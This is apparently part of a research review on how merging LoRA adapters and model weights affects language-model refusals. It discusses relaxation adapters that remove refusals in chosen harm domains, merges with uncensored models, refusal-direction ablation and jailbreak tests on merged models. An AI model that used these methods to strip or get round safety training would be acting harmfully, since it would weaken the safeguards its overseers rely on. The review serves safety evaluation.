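### Strictly orthogonal outputs can still combine

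Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, made the outputs of merged adapters exactly orthogonal for every input. Their method, Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout, randomly assigns each coordinate of a layer's output to at most one adapter. It sets each adapter's other coordinates to zero and scales up the ones it keeps, so that the adapter's average output stays the same. Two adapters never change the same coordinate, so the inner product of their outputs is always zero.

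Applied to the earlier counterexample, the method changes nothing. Suppose u = (½, ½, ½, ½), so that each adapter's push of 0.3u is (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). If adapter 1 gets the first two coordinates and adapter 2 the last two, the rescaled pushes are

(0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.3, 0.3)

These are perpendicular, and they add up to (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which is again 0.6u.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an image generator, SDXL, with 30 adapters, each trained on one object or animal. They merged every pair and generated 1,740 images with each of three methods: a direct sum, ordinary dropout (in which the adapters may keep the same coordinates) and the orthogonal version. Five people judged which of two images better represented both concepts. They preferred the direct sum to the orthogonal merge in 81.3% of comparisons, and the orthogonal merge to ordinary dropout in 52.7%,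 which is close to chance.

Orthogonality brought almost no benefit over ordinary dropout, the comparison that isolates its effect. The direct sum probably did best because both kinds of dropout made the images look worse. The adapters were also highly redundant, since an adapter with 90% of its output coordinates removed still produced a recognisable version of its concept. If relaxation adapters are similarly redundant, giving each one separate coordinates would not stop them from having the same effect. However, the experiment did not measure refusals, and a blend of two objects in a picture is only loosely analogous to a refusal boundary.

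### Most adapters are nearly orthogonal anyway

Researchers usually report orthogonality as a cosine, the inner product of two updates divided by the product of their sizes. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 rank-8 adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different Wikipedia article, without trying to make them orthogonal. Across all 11,175 pairs, the average cosine was 0.0066, and every pair fell between 0.004 and 0.013.

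They also calculated that the expected value for two adapters with identical training signals but different random starting A matrices is about 0.0018. It is this low because each adapter starts with eight random input directions out of several thousand, and two such sets barely overlap. Even adapters that learn the same thing can therefore look almost orthogonal. The actual average was nearly four times higher, which suggests that training moved the A matrices towards input directions the adapters share.

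The adapters' behaviour overlapped far more than their weights did. When the model had an article in its prompt, a randomly chosen adapter trained on a different article gave 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter gave. Each adapter had mostly learned a general skill, finding answers in a supplied text. Relaxation adapters may also have nearly orthogonal weights but share an effect, making the model answer requests it normally declines.

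Merging nearly orthogonal adapters also lost most of what was specific to each one. In merges of 16 or more, the model kept only 12% to 16% of the adapters' gain in recalling facts without the article, while a single adapter trained on all the articles together kept 94%. However, averaging had reduced each adapter to a sixteenth of its strength or less, which could explain the loss even if the adapters did not interfere with each other.

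In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) tested whether the cosine predicts which pairs will interfere. Zhu scaled six LoRA adapters, including one for safety, to the same size and merged pairs of them. Zhu measured interference as how far the merged model's next-token probabilities departed from those predicted by adding the adapters' separate effects. Across nine held-out pairs, interference had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the cosine. Nine pairs are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the result gives no reason to rely on the cosine.

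The cosine is a single number for each pair of adapters, so it also can't capture how much their interference varies between prompts. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026), a companion study that did not measure harmful answers, compared the interaction between a coding adapter and a safety adapter with their separate effects. The interaction was 3.0% as large on mathematics prompts and 9.3% as large on general instructions, even though the weights, and therefore the cosine, were the same.

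Zhu also removed the cross term from merged models whose coding performance had collapsed, but performance barely recovered. Most of the damage came from the shifts that each adapter makes alone, and making the adapters orthogonal to each other does not remove those shifts.

### When one update is much larger

The cosine also doesn't measure the adapters' strength. If the second adapter in the counterexample were five times as strong, the combined push would be 0.3u + 1.5u = 1.8u, and the cosine would still be zero.

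In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) report a merge in which size may have mattered a great deal. They retrained all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to make two versions. They trained one to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm and the other to refuse jailbreak prompts. The two task vectors had a cosine of 0.011. They then merged the models in four ways, giving each model equal weight. The merge results are in per cent.

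| Model | Harm levels classified correctly | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP (averages along an arc) | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Every merge preserved refusal but lost classification. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the refuser's task vector, which was four to five times larger than the classifier's in every block. The refuser was trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000.

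TIES makes such an imbalance worse because it usually keeps the sign of the larger update. Orthogonal updates can still have opposite signs in some positions. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, −2) have an inner product of zero, but in the second position TIES would keep only the −2 and discard the 1. In the Gemma merges, TIES kept the refuser's sign in 73.5% of these conflicts. In *Orthogonal Yet Coupled*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that strengthening one part of an update changed how TIES merged another part orthogonal to it, which can't happen in a plain sum.

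Choudhary and colleagues tested the role of size by retraining the refuser on 9,000 examples, the same number as the classifier. The share of its weights that changed by more than 0.002 dropped from 0.10% to 0.002%. If the imbalance had caused the collapse, classification should have recovered. Instead, it fell slightly under the plain average, from 12.7% to 10.5%, and stayed near zero under TIES. The results fit the size explanation only under DARE with TIES, where classification rose from 0.8% to 20.0% and refusal of jailbreak prompts fell from 85.3% to 29.2%.

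Results from three of the four merging methods in the rerun count against the size explanation, although Choudhary and colleagues read the rerun as causal support for it. They acknowledge a confound, which is that the retrained refuser had a smaller update but was also weaker on its own, refusing 77% of jailbreak prompts instead of 88%. Scaling the original two task vectors to the same size before merging would separate the effect of update size from that of refusal strength, but they leave this to future work.

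The collapse could also happen if the two updates were the same size. A plain average keeps only half of the classifier's update, which may be too little to make the model classify. The merged models scored below the 25% that guessing would give, so they were probably often failing to name a harm level at all. Both fine-tunes also trained on harmful prompts, one to answer with a level and the other to refuse, and a model can't do both in the same reply. Running the classifier alone at half strength would show how much of the collapse was due to the refuser.

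## What happened when adapters that each change one domain were merged?

When Tan and colleagues merged pairs of relaxation adapters, refusal fell sharply in both target domains, as intended, and by about 13 percentage points on average in the other domains. Adding up the spillover from the single adapters predicts about ten of those points. Some merges lost no more refusals than predicted, but one lost 23 points more than that in a single domain. When each adapter instead added refusals, most merging methods made the model refuse nearly everything.

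### Relaxation adapters in pairs

Tan and colleagues merged adapters in pairs, drawing on their adapters for violence, hate, disinformation, sexual content and illegal activity. They added the two adapters' weight changes at full strength and did no further training. They tested five of the ten possible pairs on four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5). They report no merges of three or more adapters, and none that include the chemistry, biosecurity or cybersecurity adapters.

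The best results come close to what a provider would want, with refusal falling sharply in the two target domains and much less elsewhere. Llama 2 originally refused every test prompt. After the hate and disinformation adapters were merged, it refused only 6.6% of hate prompts and 12.2% of disinformation prompts, about the same as with each adapter alone (8.0% and 9.2%). It still refused 96.4% of prompts on violence, 94.7% on sexual content and 90.7% on illegal activity. The same pair did even better on Qwen 14B, where refusal outside the two targets fell by at most 2.4 points.

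The merged models also still answered most requests in the domains that their adapters were meant to open. No target domain had a refusal rate above 23% after a merge. General ability barely changed, so damage to the model can't explain the lost refusals. The lowest MMLU score among the merged Llama 3.1 models was 61.8%, compared with 63.6% for the original.

Merged adapters usually beat conditional activation steering, although Tan and colleagues conclude that they consistently beat the alternatives. When both methods were used to relax refusal of disinformation and sexual content on Llama 3.1, refusal of illegal activity stayed at 88.9% with steering but fell to 70.4% with merged adapters. However, steering was less effective at relaxing refusal where intended, since the model still refused 41% of the sexual prompts it was supposed to answer.

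### Do the losses add up?

Tan and colleagues don't compare the merged models with the sum of the single-adapter effects, but their tables contain the numbers needed to do so. The calculations below apply the earlier formula, R(A) + R(B) − R(base), to their published rates. The clearest failure is the merge of disinformation and sexual content on Llama 3.1, shown here in per cent:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Violence | Hate | Illegal activity |
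|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Disinformation adapter | 95.2 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| Sexual-content adapter | 95.2 | 91.5 | 94.4 |
| Merged, predicted by addition | 90.4 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
| Merged, measured | 73.5 | 68.9 | 70.4 |

Each adapter alone lowered the refusal rate by less than ten points in any of these domains. The merged model refused about 70% of the prompts in each domain, whereas someone who had tested only the single adapters would have expected at least 82%.

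The next table shows the excess spillover in percentage points for every usable pair, averaged over the three domains that neither adapter targets. Positive numbers mean extra lost refusals.

| Merged pair | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 7.4 | set aside | set aside | −3.3 |
| Hate and disinformation | 0.8 | −4.4 | 7.1 | −2.7 |
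| Disinformation and sexual content | 11.2 | 14.9 | −0.8 | 1.9 |
| Sexual content and illegal activity | 1.2 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| Illegal activity and violence | 13.5 | set aside | set aside | −3.3 |

Addition is much more reliable for the average over all 16 merges, where the excess is 2.3 points, than for any one merge. Of the 48 individual refusal rates, eight were more than ten points below the prediction, and none was more than ten points above it. The larger errors therefore tend to be toward less refusal than predicted, which is the direction a provider would worry about. The largest error came from merging the illegal activity and violence adapters on Llama 2, where addition predicts 94.5% refusal on sexual content and the measured rate was 71.6%.

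No pair of domains caused problems on every model. The pair of disinformation and sexual content had a large excess on both Llama models and almost none on either Qwen model. Hate and disinformation, which clearly overlap in subject, caused a problem only on Qwen 7B. A provider therefore couldn't assume that a pair's result on one model holds for another.

### How far to trust the rates

The table leaves out four results because Tan and colleagues' published data contains an error. Their table of merges for Qwen 7B repeats Llama 3.1's base refusal rates, which differ from the Qwen rates in their single-adapter table. Two of its merged rows, violence with hate and illegal activity with violence, also match the Llama rows to the last digit in all five domains. For each pair, at least one model's results must be wrong, and it isn't possible to tell which from the numbers. Leaving these rows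 out doesn't hide a failure, because their average refusal rates are above the additive prediction for either model. The calculations for the other Qwen 7B pairs use the base rates from the single-adapter table.

The Llama 2 table of merges contains another copying error. Its row for AutoDAN, a prompt-based attack, matches the single-adapter table's row for ordinary fine-tuning in every entry but one. The comparison above doesn't use the AutoDAN row, but the error is a reason to want to see the raw outputs.

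The test sets also look smaller than described. Tan and colleagues report over 200 prompts in each domain and used a fifth for training, so at least 160 should remain for testing. Yet every illegal-activity rate for their adapters on Llama 3.1 fits a whole number of prompts out of 54. For example, 70.4% is 38 out of 54 and 88.9% is 48 out of 54. Many rates in the other domains fit test sets of 83 prompts for violence, 106 for hate, 98 for disinformation and 95 for sexual content. The five test sets would then total 436 prompts instead of about 950.

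With 54 prompts, one changed answer moves the rate by almost two points, so most of the small values in the excess table could be noise. The 14.9-point excess on Llama 3.1 is less likely to be noise. If the smaller test sets are right, it amounts to 36 lost refusals out of 243 prompts, spread over three domains.

Tan and colleagues report averages over three training runs without giving the spread. On Llama 3.1, every average is a whole multiple of 1/54. Averages of runs that differed would often fall between those multiples, so these figures may come from single runs or from runs that were nearly identical. If so, a large excess could be the result of an unlucky pair of adapters and not recur in another training run.

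They also detected refusals by looking for keywords. An evasive or garbled reply without the usual phrases would count as an answer, and a harmful answer that included an apology would count as a refusal. If merging changes how the model words its replies, the measured excess could be too high or too low.

### Why might some merges lose more than others?

The merges seem to differ in overall strength. In seven of the 16, refusal in the two target domains was lower on average than with each domain's own adapter alone, and the average excess spillover was 7.8 points. In the other nine, target refusal was slightly higher than before merging, and the average excess spillover was −1.9 points.

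The failed merge on Llama 3.1 shows this most clearly. Refusal of disinformation prompts fell from 15.3% with its own adapter to 3.1% after merging, and refusal of sexual prompts fell from 15.7% to 5.3%. The two adapters seem to have reinforced each other on all kinds of harmful prompts, including those outside the target domains. This would make sense if both push along a shared refusal direction. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only 16 merges and many of them share an adapter.

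On Qwen 14B, by contrast, refusal rose in all ten target-domain measurements, by between one and nine points. The merged model also usually kept more refusals in other domains than adding the adapters' separate effects would predict.

The merged model can refuse more often than addition predicts even if the adapters don't interfere with each other. If each adapter alone unlocks the same ten of 100 prompts that the model would otherwise refuse, addition counts those ten twice and predicts 80% refusal, but a merged model that unlocked only those ten would refuse 90%. A stricter test compares the merged model with whichever adapter alone lowered refusal more in that domain. In nine of 15 cases, Qwen 14B refused more prompts with both adapters merged than with that adapter alone, so the other adapter appears to have undone some of its spillover. Most of these differences are small enough to be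 noise in any one domain, but together with the weaker effects in the target domains, they suggest that the adapters partly cancel each other.

The refusal rates can't show whether the large excesses on the Llama models come from a true interaction inside the network. As the earlier examples with refusal margins showed, two effects that add exactly can still make the refusal rate drop suddenly once enough prompts cross the threshold. Tan and colleagues measured an initial refusal probability when searching for refusal directions. A similar score for the merged models would help settle the question, but they report only refusal rates for those models.

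Tan and colleagues' best evidence about the inside of the merged model is a series of two-dimensional maps of its activations. Each adapter changes a single block of the network. In the maps, disinformation prompts cross from the refusal region to the compliance region at layer 13, and hate prompts cross at layer 14. With both adapters merged, each group of prompts takes nearly the same path as with its own adapter, and the other groups stay where they were. Tan and colleagues take this as confirmation that their training eliminates interference between adapters.

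That conclusion is too strong. The maps show the hate and disinformation pair, which is one of the better pairs on three of the four models. They also compress thousands of dimensions into two, so they might not show a small shift that moves a prompt over the threshold. And the single-layer bound doesn't cover two adapters in different blocks.

Rounding is another possible cause, but its effects are usually small. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, folding adapters from two training methods into the 16-bit weights changed the average headline rates of a small Gemma model by one point or less. Rounding could contribute to the small deviations here but is unlikely to explain a 15-point loss.

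A more useful control would be a single adapter trained on both target domains at once. If it lost as many refusals as the merge, the cause would be relaxing those two domains together, not merging. Tan and colleagues' merging tables compare the merge only with AutoDAN and conditional steering. By their timings, finding a refusal direction and training an adapter for Llama 3.1 takes about four and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card, so the missing comparison would be quick to run.

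### Adapters that add refusals

In *LOCKET*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) merged adapters for the opposite purpose. They imagine a chatbot company that sells features separately, so that one customer pays for mathematics and another for help with database queries. Each adapter locks one feature by making the model refuse requests that need that feature. The company merges the adapters for the features a customer has not bought. Spillover here means that the model refuses a request for a feature the customer has paid for.

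Training penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from the original model's on ordinary conversations. On prompts for the locked feature, it makes a fixed refusal more likely and the correct answer less likely. During this refusal training, the model's internal activations are disturbed in whatever way would best restore the answer, so that the lock also withstands attempts to bypass it.

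Locking one feature at a time worked well. On DeepSeek-7B-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, He and colleagues separately locked mathematics, SQL database queries, summarising and general knowledge. Each time, the score on the locked feature fell to zero, and no other score fell by more than three points.

He and colleagues then merged three locks and left one feature open. With most merging methods, the model refused requests for the open feature too. They report that it repeated "Sorry, sorry" to every prompt. The table gives percentage scores on the open feature. The scores for mathematics and general knowledge measure correct answers, and the other two measure how many words the output shares with a reference answer.

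| Permitted feature | Original model | Seven standard methods | DARE with TIES | Locket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| SQL | 93 | 0 | 93 | 94 |
| Summarising | 23 | 0 to 6 | 22 | 24 |
| General knowledge | 53 | 0 | 54 | 53 |

DARE with TIES kept the permitted feature open only by losing the locks on the others, where the model still scored between 29% and 48% on average. The seven other methods kept locked scores at or below 3% but also locked the permitted feature. Only Locket's own method kept the permitted feature open and every locked score at zero.

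This resembles the worst case described earlier, in which each adapter passes its test alone but the merge fails. But He and colleagues also limited the strength of the single adapters they tested, while the standard merges had no such limit. They don't report how a single adapter at full strength affects the other features, so some of the damage may have been there before merging.

### Limiting the largest singular value

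He and colleagues explain the failure by the adapters' shared output. Every lock teaches the model to refuse, so adding the locks strengthens the same refusal directions until they override everything else. Their remedy is to keep the merged update no stronger than the strongest single adapter. They measure strength by the update's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, which is the most by which the matrix can stretch any input:

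‖ΔW‖₂ = the largest value of ‖ΔWh‖ / ‖h‖ over all inputs h

For each layer, they set a cap equal to the largest adapter norm times τ, a number between 0 and 1. They add the adapters as usual, and if the norm of the sum exceeds the cap, they scale the layer's whole update down to the cap.

The earlier example of two orthogonal updates shows how this can help. Suppose u now points towards refusing, and the adapters uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ lock mathematics and SQL respectively. A request for a summary, which the customer has paid for, has a component of 0.3 along each of v₁ and v₂, so it receives a combined push of 0.6. If the model refuses above 0.5, it wrongly refuses this request. The merged update u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ has norm √2, so capping the norm at 1 multiplies the update by about 0.71. The push on the summary request falls to 0.42, and the model answers. A mathematics request with a component of 1 along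 v₁ and none along v₂ still gets a push of 0.71, so the model refuses it.

The cap shrinks both pushes by the same proportion. It works only because the mathematics request started with a stronger push than the summary request, so the threshold can fit between them. If τ fell below 0.71 in this example, the lock on mathematics would fail. He and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice and chose a different τ, from 0.45 to 0.9, for each model and combination of locks.

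Locket has an advantage in the comparison because the researchers selected τ using 100 examples from each test set, while the standard methods ran at their recommended settings. The detailed comparison also omits a plain sum with one tuned coefficient, which would weaken the merged update too. The results show that weakening the merge can restore access to permitted features, but not that the singular value is a better guide than trial and error to how much to weaken it.

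On the four main features, the capped merges locked everything they were meant to lock. The largest loss on a permitted feature was seven points, for mathematics on Llama 3 8B when SQL and general knowledge were locked. He and colleagues attribute such losses to overlap, since the general-knowledge test includes mathematics questions. They saw a similar loss on Llama 3 70B, which is far larger than any model in the relaxation experiments. Locking mathematics, SQL and summarising on that model lowered general knowledge from 81% to 75%, and the three locked features all scored zero.

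The cap worked less well as more locks were added. A test on DeepSeek-7B-Math used eight features, five of them new. The new ones were school and university subjects from the same general-knowledge benchmark, including law, psychology and philosophy. With seven features locked, the score on philosophy, the only permitted feature, had fallen from 49% to 34%. The locks were also weaker, with law scoring zero when four or five features were locked but 10% when seven were.

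Extending the two-adapter example to n adapters shows why both problems might appear together. If the adapters all push along u and respond to perpendicular input directions, their sum has norm √n. After capping, a prompt that triggers only its own lock gets a push of τ/√n, which shrinks as n grows. A permitted prompt with a component of 0.1 along every input direction gets a push of 0.1τ√n, which grows. At τ = 1, the two pushes are 0.71 and 0.14 with two adapters but 0.35 and 0.28 with eight, so it becomes hard to refuse the first prompt and answer the second. Real adapters are more complicated, and the accuracy scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

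He and colleagues also ran their jailbreak tests only on models with a single lock, where attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. They argue that a prompt that defeats a lock on its own would also defeat it in a merge, so they treat the single-lock results as an upper bound on robustness. Capping reduces each lock's share of the merged update as more locks are added, so the merged models may well be easier to attack.

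These merges may have failed so much more completely than the relaxation merges because the adapters differed in number, size and training. Tan and colleagues merged two adapters of rank 8, each in one block, whereas He and colleagues merged three of rank 64 that each added about 120 million weights. During training, Tan and colleagues also penalised changes on prompts from the other harmful domains. The lock adapters were trained to leave ordinary conversation unchanged, but their training included no examples of the other paid features. No experiment varies these factors one at a time.

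### Edits that add refusals for categories of harm

A third set of merges, by Kasliwal and colleagues, had a better result. They combined weight edits that each made a model refuse more requests in one category of harm. To build each edit, they trained one copy of the model to refuse such requests and another to comply, then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's. They limited the edit to the weights that matter most for those refusals, which are less than 5% of the total.

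They set the strength of each edit to increase refusals as much as possible while keeping refusals of harmless prompts below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice. When they combined two or three edits on Llama 3.2 3B, each category's selectivity stayed within about two points of its value before merging. So merging edits that all increase refusals doesn't necessarily make a model refuse everything.

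Selectivity here means refusing harmful prompts in the target category without refusing harmless ones. An edit can meet this definition and still change refusal in other harmful categories, as the single edits did. On Llama 3.1 8B, the crime edit alone raised refusal on SORRY-Bench, which also covers hate speech and unqualified advice, from 75% to 95.2%. A company that wants its model to refuse more harmful requests would welcome this, but a provider that wanted to tighten one domain and leave the others unchanged would consider it spillover. The two-point figure for merged edits does not measure this spillover.

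## What do merges of safe and unsafe models show more generally?

A merge that includes an unsafe model usually answers more harmful requests than the safest model in the merge does. How many more depends on the mixing weights, the base model and the difficulty of the test. This evidence applies only indirectly to relaxation adapters, because most of the studies merge whole models or add skills such as mathematics, and their unsafe models answer harmful requests on all kinds of subjects rather than in one chosen domain.

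### One unsafe model in the mix

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues merged general chat models, which mostly refuse harmful requests, with specialist models that often answer them. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to assess the answers. The table shows the percentage of safe answers after merging with TIES.

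| Model | Mistral 7B and MAmmoTH (science) | Llama 3 8B and OpenBioLLM (biology) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Specialist alone | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| Merged, grid search over mixing weights | 72.7 | 89.3 |
| Merged, automatic search using specialist questions | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| Merged, automatic search using specialist questions and refusals | 78.1 | 96.0 |

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the Mistral pair better than the Llama pair. With the grid search, the Llama merge stayed much closer in safety to its safe parent than to its unsafe one. The Mistral merge fell below the midpoint between its parents, and the first automatic search made it less safe than either parent.

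A merge of three models did worse still. Mistral gave 91.6% safe answers, a mathematics model called WizardMath 80.0% and MAmmoTH 65.0%, but their merge, found by an automatic search on specialist questions, gave only 49.1%. If both specialists' changes acted on Mistral at full strength and their effects simply added, the merge would score 80.0 + 65.0 − 91.6 = 53.4%. The actual score is only 4.3 points lower, so it doesn't prove that the models interacted.

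The remedy, shown in the last row, treats safety as one more skill. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the models in the merge answer them, and Llama Guard picks out the refusals. The search then looks for mixing weights that make the merged model likely to reproduce both these refusals and the specialists' answers. Including the refusals didn't reduce accuracy on biology questions (73.6%, compared with 73.2% without them). But the search only changes how the models are combined, so at least one of them must already refuse reliably.

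### Harmless and uncensored skills

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges from three chat models, two skills, four merging methods and five mixing weights, varying each separately. One skill was a harmless mathematics adapter, and the other was an "uncensored" version of the same chat model, made by removing its refusal direction. The table shows the percentage of 400 harmful requests that each model complied with when they merged by a plain weighted sum. An answer counted as compliance only if two classifiers both labelled it harmful.

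| Chat model | Unmerged | Maths, weight 0.2 | Maths, 0.6 | Maths, 1 | Uncensored, 0.2 | Uncensored, 0.6 | Uncensored, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 26.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 53.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 65.2 |

The merging method hardly mattered. For the same ingredient and weight, the four methods differed by at most 3.5 points.

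The mixing weight had a large but disproportionate effect on harmful compliance. On Llama, the first fifth of the uncensored update added one point of harmful compliance, while the last fifth added 15. One would expect this pattern if the model initially refuses most prompts by a wide margin.

The results also depended on the chat model. Mistral complied with nearly half the requests before any merge, and the harmless mathematics adapter reduced its safety as much as the uncensored model did. On Qwen and Llama, the mathematics adapter seemed to improve safety, but Ma and colleagues attribute this mostly to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text.

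They then ran adaptive tests on 50 of the requests, in which an attacker reworks a request to get past the model's refusals. Qwen's mathematics merges complied with 10–24% of the plain requests and 28–38% under attack, while Llama's rose only from 4–8% to 6–12%. Under a second kind of attack, compliance reached 66–76% for Qwen and 22–24% for Llama. For three further chat models, each merged with a mathematics adapter, compliance with plain requests was just as poor a guide to compliance under attack. Under the second attack, compliance rose from 2% to 60% on Gemma 2 9B and from 14% to 70% on a 14-billion-weight Qwen, but stayed at 14% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

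Merging mostly did not cause these failures. Without any merge, Gemma already complied with 64% of requests under the same attack, and the smaller Qwen with 76%. The larger Qwen's compliance rose from 54% to 70% after merging, a difference of only eight requests. Ma and colleagues conclude that the chat model often had the weakness from the start, although they had suspected that merging wears away the deeper part of safety training and leaves the surface refusals intact.

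### Can the weights reveal the loss?

Ma and colleagues also looked for a sign of lost safety in the weights. They subtracted an uncensored version of each chat model from the original and took the main output directions of the difference in each layer, which they call the safety subspace. Removing the top direction from Qwen raised its harmful compliance from 20% to 64% and barely changed its scores in mathematics and general knowledge, so the subspace supports refusal.

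For any task vector τ, they then calculated how much of it lies in the subspace:

overlap = ‖Pτ‖² / ‖τ‖²

where P keeps only the part of each layer's update that lies in the subspace. The overlap was about 0.001 for adapters trained on mathematics, coding, medicine, finance and law, and 0.99 for the uncensored model. The second figure is partly circular, because the subspace came from a model uncensored with the same recipe.

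Models uncensored in other ways provide a fairer test. The table shows how often Qwen complied with harmful requests after merging with three uncensored models at a weight of 0.6, first in a plain merge and then with the overlapping part of the update removed. Before merging, Qwen complied with 20% of the requests.

| How the added model lost its refusals | Overlap | Plain merge | Overlap removed |
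|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe as the subspace | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Similar recipe by someone else | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

Removing the overlap repaired more of the damage when the overlap was larger. But the fine-tuned model did as much harm as the first one, and almost all of that harm came from outside the subspace, so a low overlap is not evidence that an ingredient is safe. Ma and colleagues also tried to use the overlap and related measures to predict the increase in compliance under attack, but did no better than chance.

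The measure also ignores which prompts trigger an update's push, and that decides whether a relaxation adapter stays inside its domain.

### Undoing safety training by degrees

The unsafe model in a merge can also be the pretrained model that the chat model came from. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed the two in steps of 10% to make chat models less overconfident. They checked safety with ToxiGen, a toxic-language test on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP, on which higher scores mean more hazardous knowledge.

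| Share of chat model | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen 2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0% | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Adding 10% of the pretrained model caused about two thirds of Gemma's total drop on ToxiGen and all of Qwen's. At 10%, Gemma still followed instructions almost as well as before (76.2%, compared with 77.1%), so a test of ordinary skills would not have shown the change. Several Qwen merges scored up to 2.5 points lower on ToxiGen than the pretrained model, although Hu and colleagues say that no merge was less safe than that model.

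The flat WMDP scores are less reassuring than they look, because they measure whether a model can answer correctly, not whether it refuses to answer. The pretrained and chat models contain about the same knowledge, so merging them barely changes the scores.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) measured refusals after replacing some of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model without safety training with those of a safety-trained version. On 100 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained version refused, replacing the attention weights restored 8 refusals. Replacing the weights of the MLP layers, which process each token between attention steps, restored 61, for a total of 69. When the network was instead split into halves, replacing the first half restored 24 refusals and replacing the second restored 44, for a total of 68. Around 30 of the 100 refusals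 therefore seem to need both parts of the network.

A relaxation adapter starts from the opposite end, with a model that refuses. From that starting point, undoing the attention part loses 39 refusals and undoing the MLP part loses 92. These add up to 131, which is more than the total number of refusals that could be lost. In the same experiment, the combined effect therefore appears larger than the sum of its parts when counted from one end and smaller when counted from the other, which is another reason to measure refusal margins as well as counts.

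Zong and colleagues also found that adding more safety-trained weights sometimes reduced refusals. For instance, the number of prompts refused fell from 64 to 61 when they added the last of seven groups of MLP layers. That drop is small, and their search kept the highest count at every earlier step, so the 64 may be partly due to luck.

### Why some studies find merges safe

Studies that merge only safe models and test them with plain harmful requests tend to find no problem. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that pairwise merges of five task-specific Llama 2 models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test set. Llama 2 is unusually cautious, though, and refused every test prompt in Tan and colleagues' experiments before they made it less cautious.

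Results look worse when one of the merged models is unsafe. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged a safety-tuned Qwen model that complied with 8% of harmful requests with a reasoning model that complied with 46%. A linear merge complied with 31%, and a merge that summed task vectors complied with 40%. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that even models that each pass safety tests alone can lose refusals once merged.

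The mixing weights can make a merged model more or less safe. When Hammoud and colleagues searched for weights without considering safety, they often ended up with less safe merges. When the update that adds refusals is much larger than the other update, as in Choudhary and colleagues' merges, the merged model can keep refusing but lose the other skill.

Some merges also look safe because they are broken. In Yang and colleagues' tests, merges made with TIES and DARE complied with 2% and 0% of harmful requests, but they also solved fewer than 1% of school mathematics problems. Their output was mostly incoherent, and the classifier did not flag it as harmful. Safety scores for merged models are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of ability.

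An average across skills can hide a loss of safety. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests merged models on five skills, including safety, and scores each model by the average share of the specialist models' performance that it keeps. A merged model that kept all of the performance in the other four skills but only half in safety would still score 90%.

The effect of a merge also depends on how safe the original model was. According to *LED-Merging* (2025), a Mistral model complied with 54.75% of harmful requests before merging and 55.75% after a plain merge of safety and mathematics models. The rate barely rose, but the original model had little safety to lose. The paper's own merging method lowered the rate to 16%. When Yang and colleagues applied the same method to their Qwen models, the merged model complied with 36% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for its safe parent.

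### What carries over to relaxation adapters

The effect of strength probably carries over to merges of two relaxation adapters, so a merge that looks safe at half strength may not be safe at full strength.

The starting model should matter here too. The mathematics adapter's effect on Mistral is further evidence that some spillover may be a general effect of fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues worked with models that refused nearly everything at first, so their results may be too optimistic for models that start with weaker refusals.

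The refusal rates for merged relaxation adapters were measured with fixed prompts. Adaptive tests would also be worth running, as long as the unmerged model is tested the same way.

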